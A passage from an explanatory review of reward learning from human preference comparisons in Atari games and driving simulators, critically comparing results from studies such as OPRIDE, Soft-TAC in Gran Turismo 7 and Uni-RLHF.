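| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither algorithm is better in every game. In Enduro, DQN reached 1,600 points and A3C none, while in Beamrider A3C scored more than three times as much as DQN. The two scored about the same only in Pong and Seaquest. Someone who tested only one algorithm could easily have concluded that agents can't learn Enduro from comparisons, or that they learn Beamrider poorly.

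Besides changing the algorithm, the 2018 study used more labels and picked clips at random instead of choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed. The number of labels is unlikely to explain the largest differences, though. DQN agents scored higher with 3,400 labels than with 6,800 in both Beamrider and Q*bert. With only three runs per setting, these reversals may be noise, but it is hard to believe that 1,300 extra labels raised the Enduro score from 0 to 1,600.

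The table also changes how we should read the 2017 result on Enduro, where training on human labels worked better than training on the game's own score. That agent used A3C, which rarely discovered on its own that passing cars earns points. DQN learned the game from scripted labels, without helpful shaping from people, and human labels did no better than scripted ones in the 2018 study. The human labels in 2017 had therefore made up for a weakness of A3C, and such help matters much less when an algorithm explores the game well.

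### Human labels on games since 2025

More recent work has tried to learn more from fewer human labels. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used comparisons from 15 people with gaming experience, who each judged 50 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games. This gave 750 comparisons per game, compared with 5,500 in 2017. Training was offline, as in the Uni-RLHF study.

OPRIDE differs from earlier methods in two ways. First, it trains several estimates of value, meaning the agent's expected total future reward, and shows people the pairs of clips on which these estimates disagree most. Most methods instead choose clips whose rewards are uncertain, but some of that uncertainty doesn't matter. If two actions both lead to certain defeat, for example, it makes no difference which is slightly better.

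The second difference is that OPRIDE gives future rewards less weight where the value estimates disagree strongly. This is meant to keep the agent from pursuing a distant reward that the model has overrated and that may not exist.

Yang and colleagues compared OPRIDE with four other methods. OPRL picks pairs on which reward models disagree. Preference Transformer uses a newer type of neural network as its reward model, and a third method combines Preference Transformer with Provable Data Sharing (PDS). Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) picks pairs whose answers should give the most information.

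| Game | OPRL | Preference Transformer | Preference Transformer with PDS | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 9.6 | 9.4 | 8.5 | 15.3 | 17.8 |
| Breakout | 126 | 80 | 86 | 154 | 257 |
| Q*bert | 7,925 | 7,483 | 6,844 | 8,294 | 13,535 |
| Seaquest | 2,784 | 2,538 | 2,460 | 2,941 | 3,478 |
| Asterix | 165 | 156 | 146 | 357 | 427 |

OPRIDE came first in all five games, by a wide margin in Breakout and Q*bert, two of the games where human labels had worked poorly in earlier studies. Its Q*bert score is similar to A3C's best with 5,500 scripted labels.

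These results don't establish that 750 human answers can now replace 5,500. Offline training also depends heavily on the quality of the recorded play, because the algorithms tend to keep the agent close to it, and Yang and colleagues don't describe their Atari recordings. Their experiments with simulated robot arms show how much the contribution of the labels can vary. The labels added almost nothing on a task that involved pushing an object, where agents scored 57.5 when every reward was zero and 59.1 with OPRIDE's learned reward. They accounted for most of the score on a sweeping task, where it rose from 29.0 to 78.5.

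Yang and colleagues report no such test on Atari. They also include no agents trained on the games' scores or on scripted labels, so we can't tell from their results how much the agents lost by learning from people. Nor do they say whether the other four methods learned from the same comparisons or from their own. We can most safely conclude that the choice of offline method matters a great deal, because the highest score was at least 1.4 times the lowest in every game and more than three times the lowest in Breakout.

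*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) started from continuous ratings, a different kind of human feedback. Fifty people had watched agents learn three image-based tasks (bowling, a treasure hunt and hide and seek) and rated them throughout on a scale from −1 to 1. Such ratings are quick to give but unreliable. Early in training, people often reward an agent for trying, but later they expect results, so the same behaviour can be rated well at first and badly a few minutes later. Ji and Chen found that similar behaviour got very different ratings, though this was less obvious in bowling.

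They solve this by turning the ratings into comparisons, but only between moments that are close together. Within each five-second window, which contains ten ratings, a program compares every pair and marks the moment with the higher rating as preferred. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie. Five minutes of bowling contain about 600 ratings. If the window moves forward one rating at a time, these yield about 5,400 different pairs, nearly as many as the comparisons the 2017 contractors made in five hours. The pairs overlap heavily, so they contain far less information than 5,400 separate judgements.

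Reward models fitted to these pairs led to better agents than models fitted directly to the ratings, provided the ratings were good. In a second version, the reward models of all the participants voted on each pair. This worked well even though some participants had rated carelessly, and on the harder tasks the agents beat others trained on a detailed reward written by experts. Pooling many people's judgements may therefore protect well against label noise. But during the live phase the agents also received the task's own reward at the end of an episode, so they didn't learn the goal from people alone.

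Some recent tests with human labels use tasks other than games. For *PAWS* (2026), ten labellers who were not among its authors compared videos of two simulated robot-arm tasks, making 500 comparisons per task. Since the 2018 study, the evidence on Atari with human labels has grown mostly through offline training on a few games. The five games that Yang and colleagues tested do not include the hardest exploration games, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

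### How large are the differences between games?

Ibarz and colleagues made the widest comparison so far of learned rewards with game scores. The table gives average scores for two groups of agents, both of which used the same learning algorithm and had demonstrations. One group trained on a reward model fitted to 6,800 scripted labels and the automatic comparisons, and the other trained on the game's score. The last column gives the normalised return, which doesn't apply to Pong.

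| Game | Learned reward | Game's score | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 |
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | – |

The results range from 4% to 122% of the score-trained agent's points, with a median of about 63%. Because the labels were scripted, human error did not contribute to this spread. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison is unfair to the learned rewards, because the labelled clips covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, whereas the other agents saw the true reward at every step. This makes the median more impressive, but it applies to all nine games, so it doesn't explain why their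 results differ so much.

The games rank differently again when the agents are compared with the tester. In Pong, the tester lost by eight points on average and the agents won by 19, so Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained on the learned reward did fairly well compared with those trained on the game's score, but the tester averaged about 33,000 points, eleven times as many as the agents. Normalised return can be high because agents trained on the score also play badly.

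The worst result in the table, for Seaquest, is partly due to the experimental setup. The player's submarine has to surface regularly for air, and the agents never learned to do it. Ibarz and colleagues had removed the signal that ends a game and put a small penalty in its place. An agent could earn more by staying down and shooting than it lost by running out of air, so even a reward model that matched the scripted labels perfectly would have encouraged it to stay down.

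Scores vary about as much between studies as between games. In Breakout, agents trained on comparisons have averaged from 20 to 257 points, depending on the algorithm, the labels and the data. Pong scores are much more consistent among the better set-ups, at 18 to 20 out of a possible 21. New methods are often tested on Pong first, but success there is weak evidence that a method will work on Breakout, and even weaker evidence that it will work on Montezuma's Revenge.

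## How well do learned rewards work in driving simulators?

In driving simulators, rewards learned from about 70 human comparisons have produced sensible steering, and 118 comparisons were enough to produce distinct racing styles, while the Atari agents of 2017 needed thousands. The driving studies needed fewer because the comparisons only had to set the weights on quantities that engineers had already picked, such as speed or distance to other cars. Tests in ordinary traffic with human labels are still rare, and much recent driving research gets its labels from AI models or recordings of real drives.

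### Weighing hand-picked features

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues learned driving rewards from pairs of clips that a program designed to be as informative as possible. Several later studies used the same simulator, which shows a flat three-lane road and one other car. That car usually follows a fixed path and doesn't react. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) points out that the simulator doesn't model traffic rules explicitly.

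The reward in this approach is a weighted sum of features, numbers that a program calculates from each clip. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) used four: staying in lane, keeping up speed, pointing straight ahead and avoiding collisions. If $\phi(A)$ is the list of feature values for clip A and $w$ is the list of weights, the clip's return is $R_A = w \cdot \phi(A)$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the chance of each answer, as in the Atari studies, but the program keeps a probability for each possible set of weights instead of looking for the single best set. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

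Suppose there are only two features, speed and distance from the other car, and three possible sets of weights. Clip A scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance, while clip B scores 1 for speed and 4 for distance. The person chooses B.

| Weights (speed, distance) | Return of A minus return of B | Chance of choosing B | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.0 | 27% | 33% | 15% |
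| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 62% | 33% | 35% |
| 0.2, 0.8 | −2.0 | 88% | 33% | 50% |

This one answer lowers the average weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.4 and raises the average weight on distance from 0.5 to 0.6. The person could still care mostly about speed, because someone who does would choose B about a quarter of the time.

The real program works with 1,000 sampled sets of weights and looks for pairs of clips where either answer would rule out many of those sets. Designing one such pair for the driving task took 79 seconds, a long wait for the person answering. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to about five seconds by choosing ten pairs at a time from a large pool, but their method needs more answers in total.

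Ten people answered 150 questions each. About 70 answers were enough to produce what Bıyık and Sadigh considered safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the car only had to steer at a fixed speed. The learned reward weights were very similar for all but two people. One preferred collisions to leaving the road. The other regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them to keep up speed. This person may have disagreed more about what happened in the clips than about how to drive.

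### Learning an extra feature for each driver

If a reward function's features omit something a driver cares about, changing their weights cannot make up for it. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) therefore added one feature that a small neural network learned separately for each person. The network's inputs were the car's sideways position, heading and speed, and its distance from the other car.

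Katz and colleagues also changed the questions, because the most informative pairs of clips can be bizarre. In one pair, a car repeatedly crashed into its neighbour in the first clip, and left the road and drove backwards in the second. To let people express finer preferences, they showed pairs in which each clip was the best possible drive under some plausible set of weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had built its questions in a similar way and discarded any reward that encouraged crashing.

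Fifteen licensed drivers answered 100 questions each. The first 70 answers were used to train the network, and the other 30 to pick the best five of 40 training attempts. Each driver then judged the same 75 new pairs. The extra feature improved predictions of these choices by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-picked features already predicted best.

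The extra feature also made the best routes differ more between drivers. With only the hand-picked features, the routes were almost identical for everyone except one driver, who had often chosen clips of a car reversing. With the extra feature, all but one of the routes stayed on the road and avoided the other car. The exception was again the route for the driver whose extra feature had not helped.

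The network learned something useful from only 70 answers, despite having about 600 parameters. But the test pairs came from the same road, and a program found each "best" route by picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates. Training an agent on the reward would be a much harder test. The network's inputs included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so for one driver it scored both positions equally until Katz and colleagues added another input.

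### Turning TAC into a loss function

The strongest recent test is the Gran Turismo 7 experiment, in which Muslimani and colleagues fitted weights with Soft-TAC, a loss function based on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Write $\Delta G_k$ for the return of the first clip in pair $k$ minus the return of the second, and let the label $y_k$ be 1 if the person chose the first clip and −1 if they chose the second. For $N$ comparisons without ties,

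$$\text{TAC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k y_k \,\text{sign}(\Delta G_k)$$

A fitting procedure can't use this directly. It works by making small changes to the weights and following whatever improves the result, but a small change usually leaves every sign as it was. Soft-TAC replaces the sign with the function tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k y_k \tanh(\alpha\,\Delta G_k)$$

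$\alpha$ sets how steeply tanh rises. As $\alpha$ grows, tanh approaches the sign function and the loss approaches 1 − TAC.

Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in how it treats comparisons where the reward model strongly favors the rejected clip. Suppose the model gives the rejected clip a return that is 3 higher than the preferred clip's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the returns has magnitude 0.95 under cross-entropy, close to the maximum of 1, but 0.01 under Soft-TAC with $\alpha = 1$. Such a comparison therefore has little effect on training under Soft-TAC, which helps if the label is a mistake but hurts if it is among the most important in the dataset.

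The 10% allowance for random answers in the 2017 Atari study has a similar effect. Muslimani and colleagues compared Soft-TAC with cross-entropy without that allowance, so the advantage they found might be smaller against the 2017 method.

### When does Soft-TAC tolerate wrong labels?

Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, noisy labels lead to the same best reward function as clean ones. The argument is short. Whatever the reward model predicts for a pair, the losses for its two possible labels add up to 2. If the loss is $L$ under the correct label, it is $2 - L$ under the wrong one. A person who gets this pair wrong with probability $\eta$ therefore produces an expected loss of

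$$(1 - \eta)L + \eta(2 - L) = 2\eta + (1 - 2\eta)L$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, this is smallest when $L$ is smallest. A reward function that brings $L$ to zero on every pair is therefore also the best one for noisy labels, even if some pairs are much harder to judge than others. Cross-entropy lacks this symmetry, so the proof doesn't extend to it.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. People must be right more often than wrong on every pair, which fails if most of them share a misconception. The model must be able to represent a reward function that agrees with every correct label, but in Gran Turismo the program could adjust only one or two weights. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an $\alpha$ that grows without limit, while the experiments used an $\alpha$ of 1. The theorem is therefore a reason to try Soft-TAC, but it doesn't guarantee the results below.

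### Three driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

Gran Turismo 7 is realistic mainly in its physics. Drivers have to manage downforce and use the slipstream of other cars, and hundreds of car models handle differently. The only traffic is other racing cars, and the experiment has no pedestrians, junctions or traffic lights.

Muslimani and colleagues taught three styles, using drives in 19 car models:

- Fast driving used scripted labels. A program compared 56 solo drives by lap time, which gave 1,429 comparisons.
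- Aggressive and timid driving used human labels. Experts watched videos of 79 races, without any statistics, and ranked races in the same car from most aggressive to most timid. The rankings gave 118 comparisons, which teach timid driving if we read them in reverse.

For fast driving, the program learned only the weight on progress along the track. For the other two styles, it learned the weights on overtaking and collisions. All other weights kept their hand-set values. The table compares new agents trained on each learned reward with agents trained on the default reward, in which every weight was set by hand.

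| Style | Measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Default reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |
| Fast | Unfinished laps | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Aggressive | Collisions | 24.1 | 19.0 | 9.3 |
| Aggressive | Times off the track | 7.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking attempts | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Timid | Collisions | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Timid | Times off the track | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
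| Timid | Overtaking attempts | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Soft-TAC was clearly better than cross-entropy at teaching speed, but that result is not evidence about human labels. Training on human labels produced two very different driving styles, and the aggressive agents collided about 24 times as often as the timid ones. The evidence that Soft-TAC outperforms cross-entropy on these labels is weaker. Its aggressive agents left the track significantly more often, but the differences in timid driving fell just short of statistical significance. Aggression didn't help the agents overtake more or finish in a better place.

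These counts probably make every style look somewhat stronger than it was in a typical agent, because behaviour varied during training and Muslimani and colleagues evaluated the versions of each agent that best showed the intended style. They did this for all the rewards, so the rewards can still be compared fairly. They didn't report asking the experts to rank the finished agents.

Two rewards can have nearly the same TAC and still lead to different driving. For fast driving, training with Soft-TAC gave a progress weight of about 7, while training with cross-entropy gave about 0.5. Both rewards had a TAC of about 0.97 on the labelled drives, but they led to lap times seven seconds apart. The weight hardly affects which of two finished drives gets the higher return, but it affects how much the agent will give up for speed.

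For timid driving, the Soft-TAC reward had a TAC of about −0.27, so it agreed with the experts on little more than a third of the pairs, but it still produced timid agents. The terms with fixed weights presumably favoured the more aggressive races, and the two adjustable weights couldn't offset this. The agents drove timidly because the learned reward no longer gave points for overtaking and penalized collisions about five times as heavily as the default. In this experiment, TAC was not a reliable guide to how well the agents' behaviour matched the intended style.

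Soft-TAC's advantage may also depend on having so few weights. A model with one or two weights can't match every label, and under cross-entropy the labels it gets wrong can limit the weights. Muslimani and colleagues also converted human ratings of a simulated hopping robot into comparisons and fitted neural networks to them. Agents trained on the learned rewards averaged a task return of 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, a negligible difference. Agents trained on the task reward averaged 2,540.

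### Can AI models write and judge the rewards?

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had AI models do most of the reward design. A person supplied only a goal, such as to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and some written comments along the way.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, wrote ten reward functions as computer code.
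2. A filter kept the five with the highest TAC, based on comparisons from earlier rounds.
3. One agent trained on each of these five rewards.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can also take in images, compared all ten pairs of agents, using video and driving data. A Bradley–Terry model turned its answers into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers commented in writing on the winner's driving, and GPT-4o used the comments and the winner's reward in the next round.

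After four rounds, Ma and colleagues compared the final agents with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, which was trained on a reward that experts had refined over a long time. Each agent started last against 19 opponents. It counted as finishing last if it spent more time in collisions or off the course than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The researchers ran the whole process ten times. All ten final agents stayed within these limits, and three had a better average finishing place than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of ten stayed within the limits. A few comments from a person therefore helped a lot, even though the person never labelled a comparison.

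Ten people who knew the game also judged some of the pairs that GPT-4.1 had compared, using only the videos. They agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. GPT-4.1, which also had the driving data, agreed with them 74.1% of the time, but only 63.0% when it had video alone. The AI labels were thus nearly as good as a second person's, but mainly because the model had the driving data. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better from video.

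Ma and colleagues also tested whether TAC predicts which reward will produce the preferred agent. Its predictions were clearly better than guessing only after about 100 comparisons. A full run collected at most 40, so the filter in step 2 probably contributed little. We would expect roughly this result from sampling error alone. If comparisons were independent, a TAC based on 40 of them could have a standard error as large as 0.16, enough to put many rewards in the wrong order.

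The 2026 study seems to contradict this, since its average TAC scores hardly changed between 25 and 100 comparisons. But each average covered 30 random samples, and scores varied more between samples when the samples were small, which matters because a designer usually has only one. The 100 comparisons are also a rough guide at best, because GPT-4.1 made them and the study tested whether TAC could predict GPT-4.1's own later choices.

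### Human ratings of real traffic

For ordinary traffic, the largest recent collections of human judgements cover recorded scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, from the self-driving car company Waymo. The recordings show situations that make up less than 0.03% of driving, such as a scooter falling over in front of the car. For part of the dataset, expert labellers scored three possible five-second paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and at least one had to score above 6.

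These ratings cover cases that rules handle badly. For example, a common rule-based score penalizes leaving the road even in an emergency, when that can be the right choice. Computing the score also requires every obstacle's position and future path, which are hard to record for a flock of birds.

The scenes come from real camera footage, but the test is open-loop. A driving system proposes a path, and a program checks how closely it matches the paths that people rated highly. Nobody drives the path, so other road users can't react to it and small errors can't add up. A closed-loop simulator such as Gran Turismo carries out each decision, and the system must then respond to the resulting situation.

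The final score is an average over eleven kinds of scene. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) lists 7.84 and 7.86 among the best published results on the hidden test scenes, so the leading systems are close together. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a driving system built on a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on the human ratings raised the system's score on held-out scenes from 7.78 to 7.91.

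The same system also improved in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator, where it left the road half as often after reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, because a flawed reward could easily have made closed-loop driving worse. But staying on the road is a small part of what the raters were judging, so we still don't know whether people would prefer how the system drives in AlpaSim.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists another system, TrajHF, that uses reinforcement learning to match human driving preferences. The paper describes reinforcement learning for such systems as still at an early stage, with unstable training and heavy reliance on hand-engineered rewards. So far, few studies have used human comparisons in a closed-loop traffic simulator, though Yuan and colleagues did so with SMARTS tasks.

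### Labels without labellers

Human labels are expensive, so some studies collect a modest number and fill in the rest by other means. For *DriveCritic* (2025), people chose between two paths, one of which a human driver had taken. They chose the human driver's path in 91.7% of the 663 pairs that involved a trade-off between keeping to the lane and making progress, and in 60.4% of the 503 pairs that differed only in progress.

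Those were the test pairs. For the training pairs, the researchers assumed that people would prefer the human driver in the first case, and had GPT-5 label the second. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, the assumption is wrong for about one pair in twelve. When only progress was at stake in the test pairs, people rejected the human driver's path about 40% of the time, so how people drive doesn't reliably show what driving they prefer to watch.

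*DriveReward* (2026) is further removed from human judgement. Its reward model is a vision-language model, and in the closed-loop test the reward was the model's prediction of a rule-based driving score. Training on this reward raised a system's driving score from 40.2 to 51.4 in a benchmark built on CARLA, a city traffic simulator, even though the reward model had learned only from a different dataset. The result shows that a learned reward can carry over to a new simulator, but not that it reflects what people want beyond what the rules already measure.

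Recordings of real drives can also supply comparisons. *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (Tian and Goel, 2025) uses them for traffic simulation, where a model has to move up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians for eight seconds. The model produced 64 versions of each recorded scene. A program marked the 16 versions most similar to the recording as better than the 16 least similar, and the model trained directly on these comparisons, without a separate reward model.

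The realism score measures how likely real traffic is under the model's simulations. Training on the comparisons raised the score from 0.721 to 0.739, but with only about one comparison for every two scenes, it fell below 0.721.

This method needs no labellers, but somebody has to define similarity. Tian and Goel compared scenes on five features, giving collisions a weight of 10, distance to the edge of the road 5, clearance from other road users 2, and control effort and speed 1 each. They set these weights by hand, whereas Bıyık and Sadigh had used human comparisons to find weights of this kind. When Tian and Goel used only the comfort feature, realism dropped to 0.705.

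## What happened when one study used the same method for games and driving?

In Uni-RLHF, Yuan and colleagues trained agents on five Atari games and three driving tasks, using comparisons from one team of paid workers. In both the games and the driving tasks, agents trained on these human labels often did about as well as agents trained on the task reward. These results are weaker evidence that the method carries over from one kind of task to another than they seem, because agents trained offline can do well even when the reward is wrong. The study didn't test for this, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the labels.

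### How the study worked

About 100 workers, aged 18 to 45 and from many professions, made the comparisons. None had research experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. For each task they judged 2,000 pairs of clips, choosing the left clip, the right clip or a tie. Before starting, they saw five pairs that the researchers had already judged, with an explanation of each answer.

Yuan and colleagues fitted a reward model to the answers and trained an agent on it offline. They then repeated the training with scripted labels and with the task reward itself. Every result is an average of three training runs.

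The driving tasks take place in the SMARTS simulator. In "cruise", the car travels along a three-lane road and has to finish in a particular lane. "Cut-in" uses the same kind of road, but other drivers change lanes aggressively or brake suddenly. In the left-turn task, the car crosses a junction and merges into one of two lanes.

The recipe was the same for games and driving, but most of the details were not:

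| | Atari | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | 40 steps, about 2 seconds of video | 50 steps, or 5 seconds of driving played back in about 3.3 |
| Input | Screen images | Numbers describing the car, the route and nearby traffic |
| Recordings | Play from the middle of another agent's training | 800 drives by a middling agent and 200 by an expert one |
| Preparation | At least ten minutes of playing the game | A ranked list of written rules |
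| Offline algorithm | Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) | Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) |
| Measure of success | Game score | Share of drives that succeed |

Both algorithms guard against the main danger of offline training, that the agent overrates actions that never occur in the recordings. CQL lowers its estimates for such actions, and IQL avoids estimating them.

### What the workers had to judge

The instructions for the games more or less restated the scoring rules. A clip was better if the player scored more in Breakout, Enduro or Q\*bert, won more points and lost fewer in Pong, or landed more punches and took fewer in Boxing.

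The driving instructions were much more detailed. For the two straight-road tasks, workers applied these rules in order:

1. A car that reaches the end of the route beats one that doesn't. A car that leaves the road or collides loses to one that does neither.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, the faster car wins.
3. If only one car stays in the target lane throughout, it wins.
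4. If the cars spend about the same time in the target lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, the worker may call a tie.

The left-turn rules were simpler. After the checks on arrival and safety, the faster car won, with a tie allowed if the speeds differed by less than the same 0.2 metres per second.

Over a five-second clip, a car that is faster by 3 metres per second travels 15 metres farther, which people can see. A car that is faster by 0.2 metres per second travels one metre farther, which seems very hard to judge from two separate videos. The straight-road rules also don't cover the case where both cars stay in the target lane and one is faster by 1 metre per second, so the worker has to decide without a rule.

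### Does 98% agreement show good judgement?

Yuan and colleagues checked the quality of the labels on the left-turn task. Experts first labelled a sample of 300 clips. Five workers then labelled 100 clips each in three settings. In the first, they had only the task description. In the second, they also had the five worked examples. In the third, the researchers also filtered the labels against a set of expert answers. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition and reached 98% in the third setting.

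This is a good result for anyone who needs clean labels from untrained people. It is much weaker evidence that people can recognise good driving, because the rules settle almost every left-turn pair, and a program that knew each car's position and speed could apply them. Workers could reach 98% by reading the rules and watching carefully, whatever they thought of the driving.

Part of the rise in the figure is also automatic, because the filter removes labels that disagree with the experts before agreement with them is measured. The filter can't distinguish a careless worker from one who has a considered but different view of good driving, which is a real drawback in a method meant to find out what people want.

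If workers mostly followed the list of rules, then comparing human and scripted labels in the driving results below mostly means comparing a ranked list that puts safety before speed with the eight-part sum that makes up the task reward. A script that applied the ranked list would have shown how much the workers themselves contributed, but the study didn't include one.

### The Atari results

The table gives average scores, with the spread between the three runs after the ± sign.

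| Game | Task reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |

Human labels gave a higher average than scripted labels in all five games, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that human labels consistently work better. They suggest that people notice details of play that the score leaves out.

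But in three of the games, the differences are tiny compared with the spread. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs needed in each group is $16(\sigma/\delta)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the spread and $\delta$ the difference to detect. For the 2.1-point difference in Boxing, the rule gives about 300 runs of each kind, while the study had only three of each. The Q\*bert difference is large, but the scripted runs varied so much that a t-test on the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.15. Only the Breakout difference is reasonably clear, with a p-value of about 0.04. These calculations also understate the uncertainty, because there was only one set of 2,000 human labels per game, and another group of workers might have produced a different result.

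Even the Breakout result probably comes from the extra information in the human labels about what would happen next, rather than from people's better judgement. The scripted labels came from the game's score, so they can't have taught the wrong goal. Yet the agents trained on them averaged 3 points, which means they hardly learned to play. This is probably because no brick breaks in many two-second clips. When neither clip in a pair shows a brick breaking, a script has to call a tie, while a person may notice that one paddle is about to miss the ball.

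Agents trained on human labels matched those trained on the game's own points in Enduro and Q\*bert, but reached 82% of their score in Boxing and only 42% in Breakout. In Pong, both kinds of label led to higher scores than training on the points. A learned reward can't measure points more accurately than the points themselves, so the difference in Pong must come from how easily the agent learns from each reward, or from luck.

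### The driving results

These figures are the share of drives that succeeded.

| Task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
| Left turn | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Cut-in | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

Agents did clearly better with human labels than with scripted ones on the left turn and better by a smaller margin in cruise, while the cut-in results are too close to separate. Averaged over all three tasks, agents succeeded in 71% of drives with human labels, 63% with scripted labels and 70% with the task reward. Human labels and the task reward differed much more on individual tasks than on average. On the left turn, agents failed in 30% of drives with human labels and 47% with the task reward. In cruise, they failed in 38% of drives with human labels and 29% with the task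 reward.

Yuan and colleagues also measured average speed and discomfort for two of the three groups of agents. Discomfort is the sum of the car's jerk in a straight line and its jerk when turning.

| Task | Speed, task reward | Speed, human labels | Discomfort, task reward | Discomfort, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 13.65 | 12.61 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Left turn | 9.75 | 10.04 | 7.10 | 6.98 |
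| Cut-in | 13.84 | 13.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The study describes the agents trained on human labels as more cautious and more likely to follow the rules. Its example is a left turn in which the agent trained on the task reward runs into the vehicle ahead, while the agent trained on human labels stops and waits. The averages barely support this description. The agents trained on human labels drove about 8% slower in the cruise task, where they also failed more often, and slightly faster in the other two. The differences in comfort are no larger than the variation between runs, and we wouldn't expect much improvement because the workers' rules never mention comfort.

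### Is the driving reward a good yardstick?

Matching a hand-written reward is impressive only if that reward is good, and there are signs that this one was a weak benchmark. Agents trained offline on it succeeded in only 53% to 85% of drives, although a fifth of the recorded drives came from an agent that succeeded at least 95% of the time. The stated success rates of the two recorded agents imply that between about 51% and 84% of all recorded drives succeeded. The trained agents therefore succeeded about as often as the recorded drives did overall.

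If the expert agent had learned from the same eight-part reward, the weakness is in the offline training. But the reward also has problems. Each step in the correct lane earns 0.3, which cancels the time penalty, so a car parked in that lane loses nothing. If the reward for distance is one point per metre, a car that drives 41 metres and then hits another vehicle earns more than the parked car. Knox and colleagues found the same fault in seven published driving rewards. As printed, the bonus for finishing within 20 metres of the goal also gets larger the farther away the car stops, though that may only be a misprint.

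The choice of measure also affects which labels look better. In driving, the success rate favours the human labels because it counts safe arrivals, which are also the first priority in the workers' rules, whereas the task reward combines safe arrival with lane changes, time and distance. In Atari, scoring agents by points favours the scripted labels, because that test is partly circular for them.

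### Do human labels generally beat scripted ones?

Yuan and colleagues say on a conference poster that human labels are comparable or even superior to scripted ones in most environments. "Comparable" is fair, but whether human labels are superior depends on the rest of the set-up.

The study's clearest evidence comes from its tests on simulated robots. The tests used 24 datasets in three groups, three offline algorithms and two kinds of reward model, which gives 18 pairs of group averages comparing human labels with scripted ones. Human labels did better in 7 of the 18 pairs. With IQL, the algorithm the study used for driving, scripted labels did better in all six pairs, usually by a little.

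One group of tasks consisted of walking, hopping and running. With an algorithm called TD3BC and a simple neural network as the reward model, the score on these tasks was 51.9 using human labels and 74.8 using scripted ones. When a version of Preference Transformer replaced the simple network, the score was 71.8 using human labels and 63.3 using scripted ones. The labels were the same both times, so the choice of network alone reversed the result. Yuan and colleagues tested only one algorithm and one kind of reward model on Atari, so the human labels' lead in all five games might not hold with a different algorithm or reward model.

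### How can an agent succeed with the wrong reward?

A bad reward usually produces bad behaviour when an agent trains online. Offline training keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is decent, the agent may behave decently whatever the reward.

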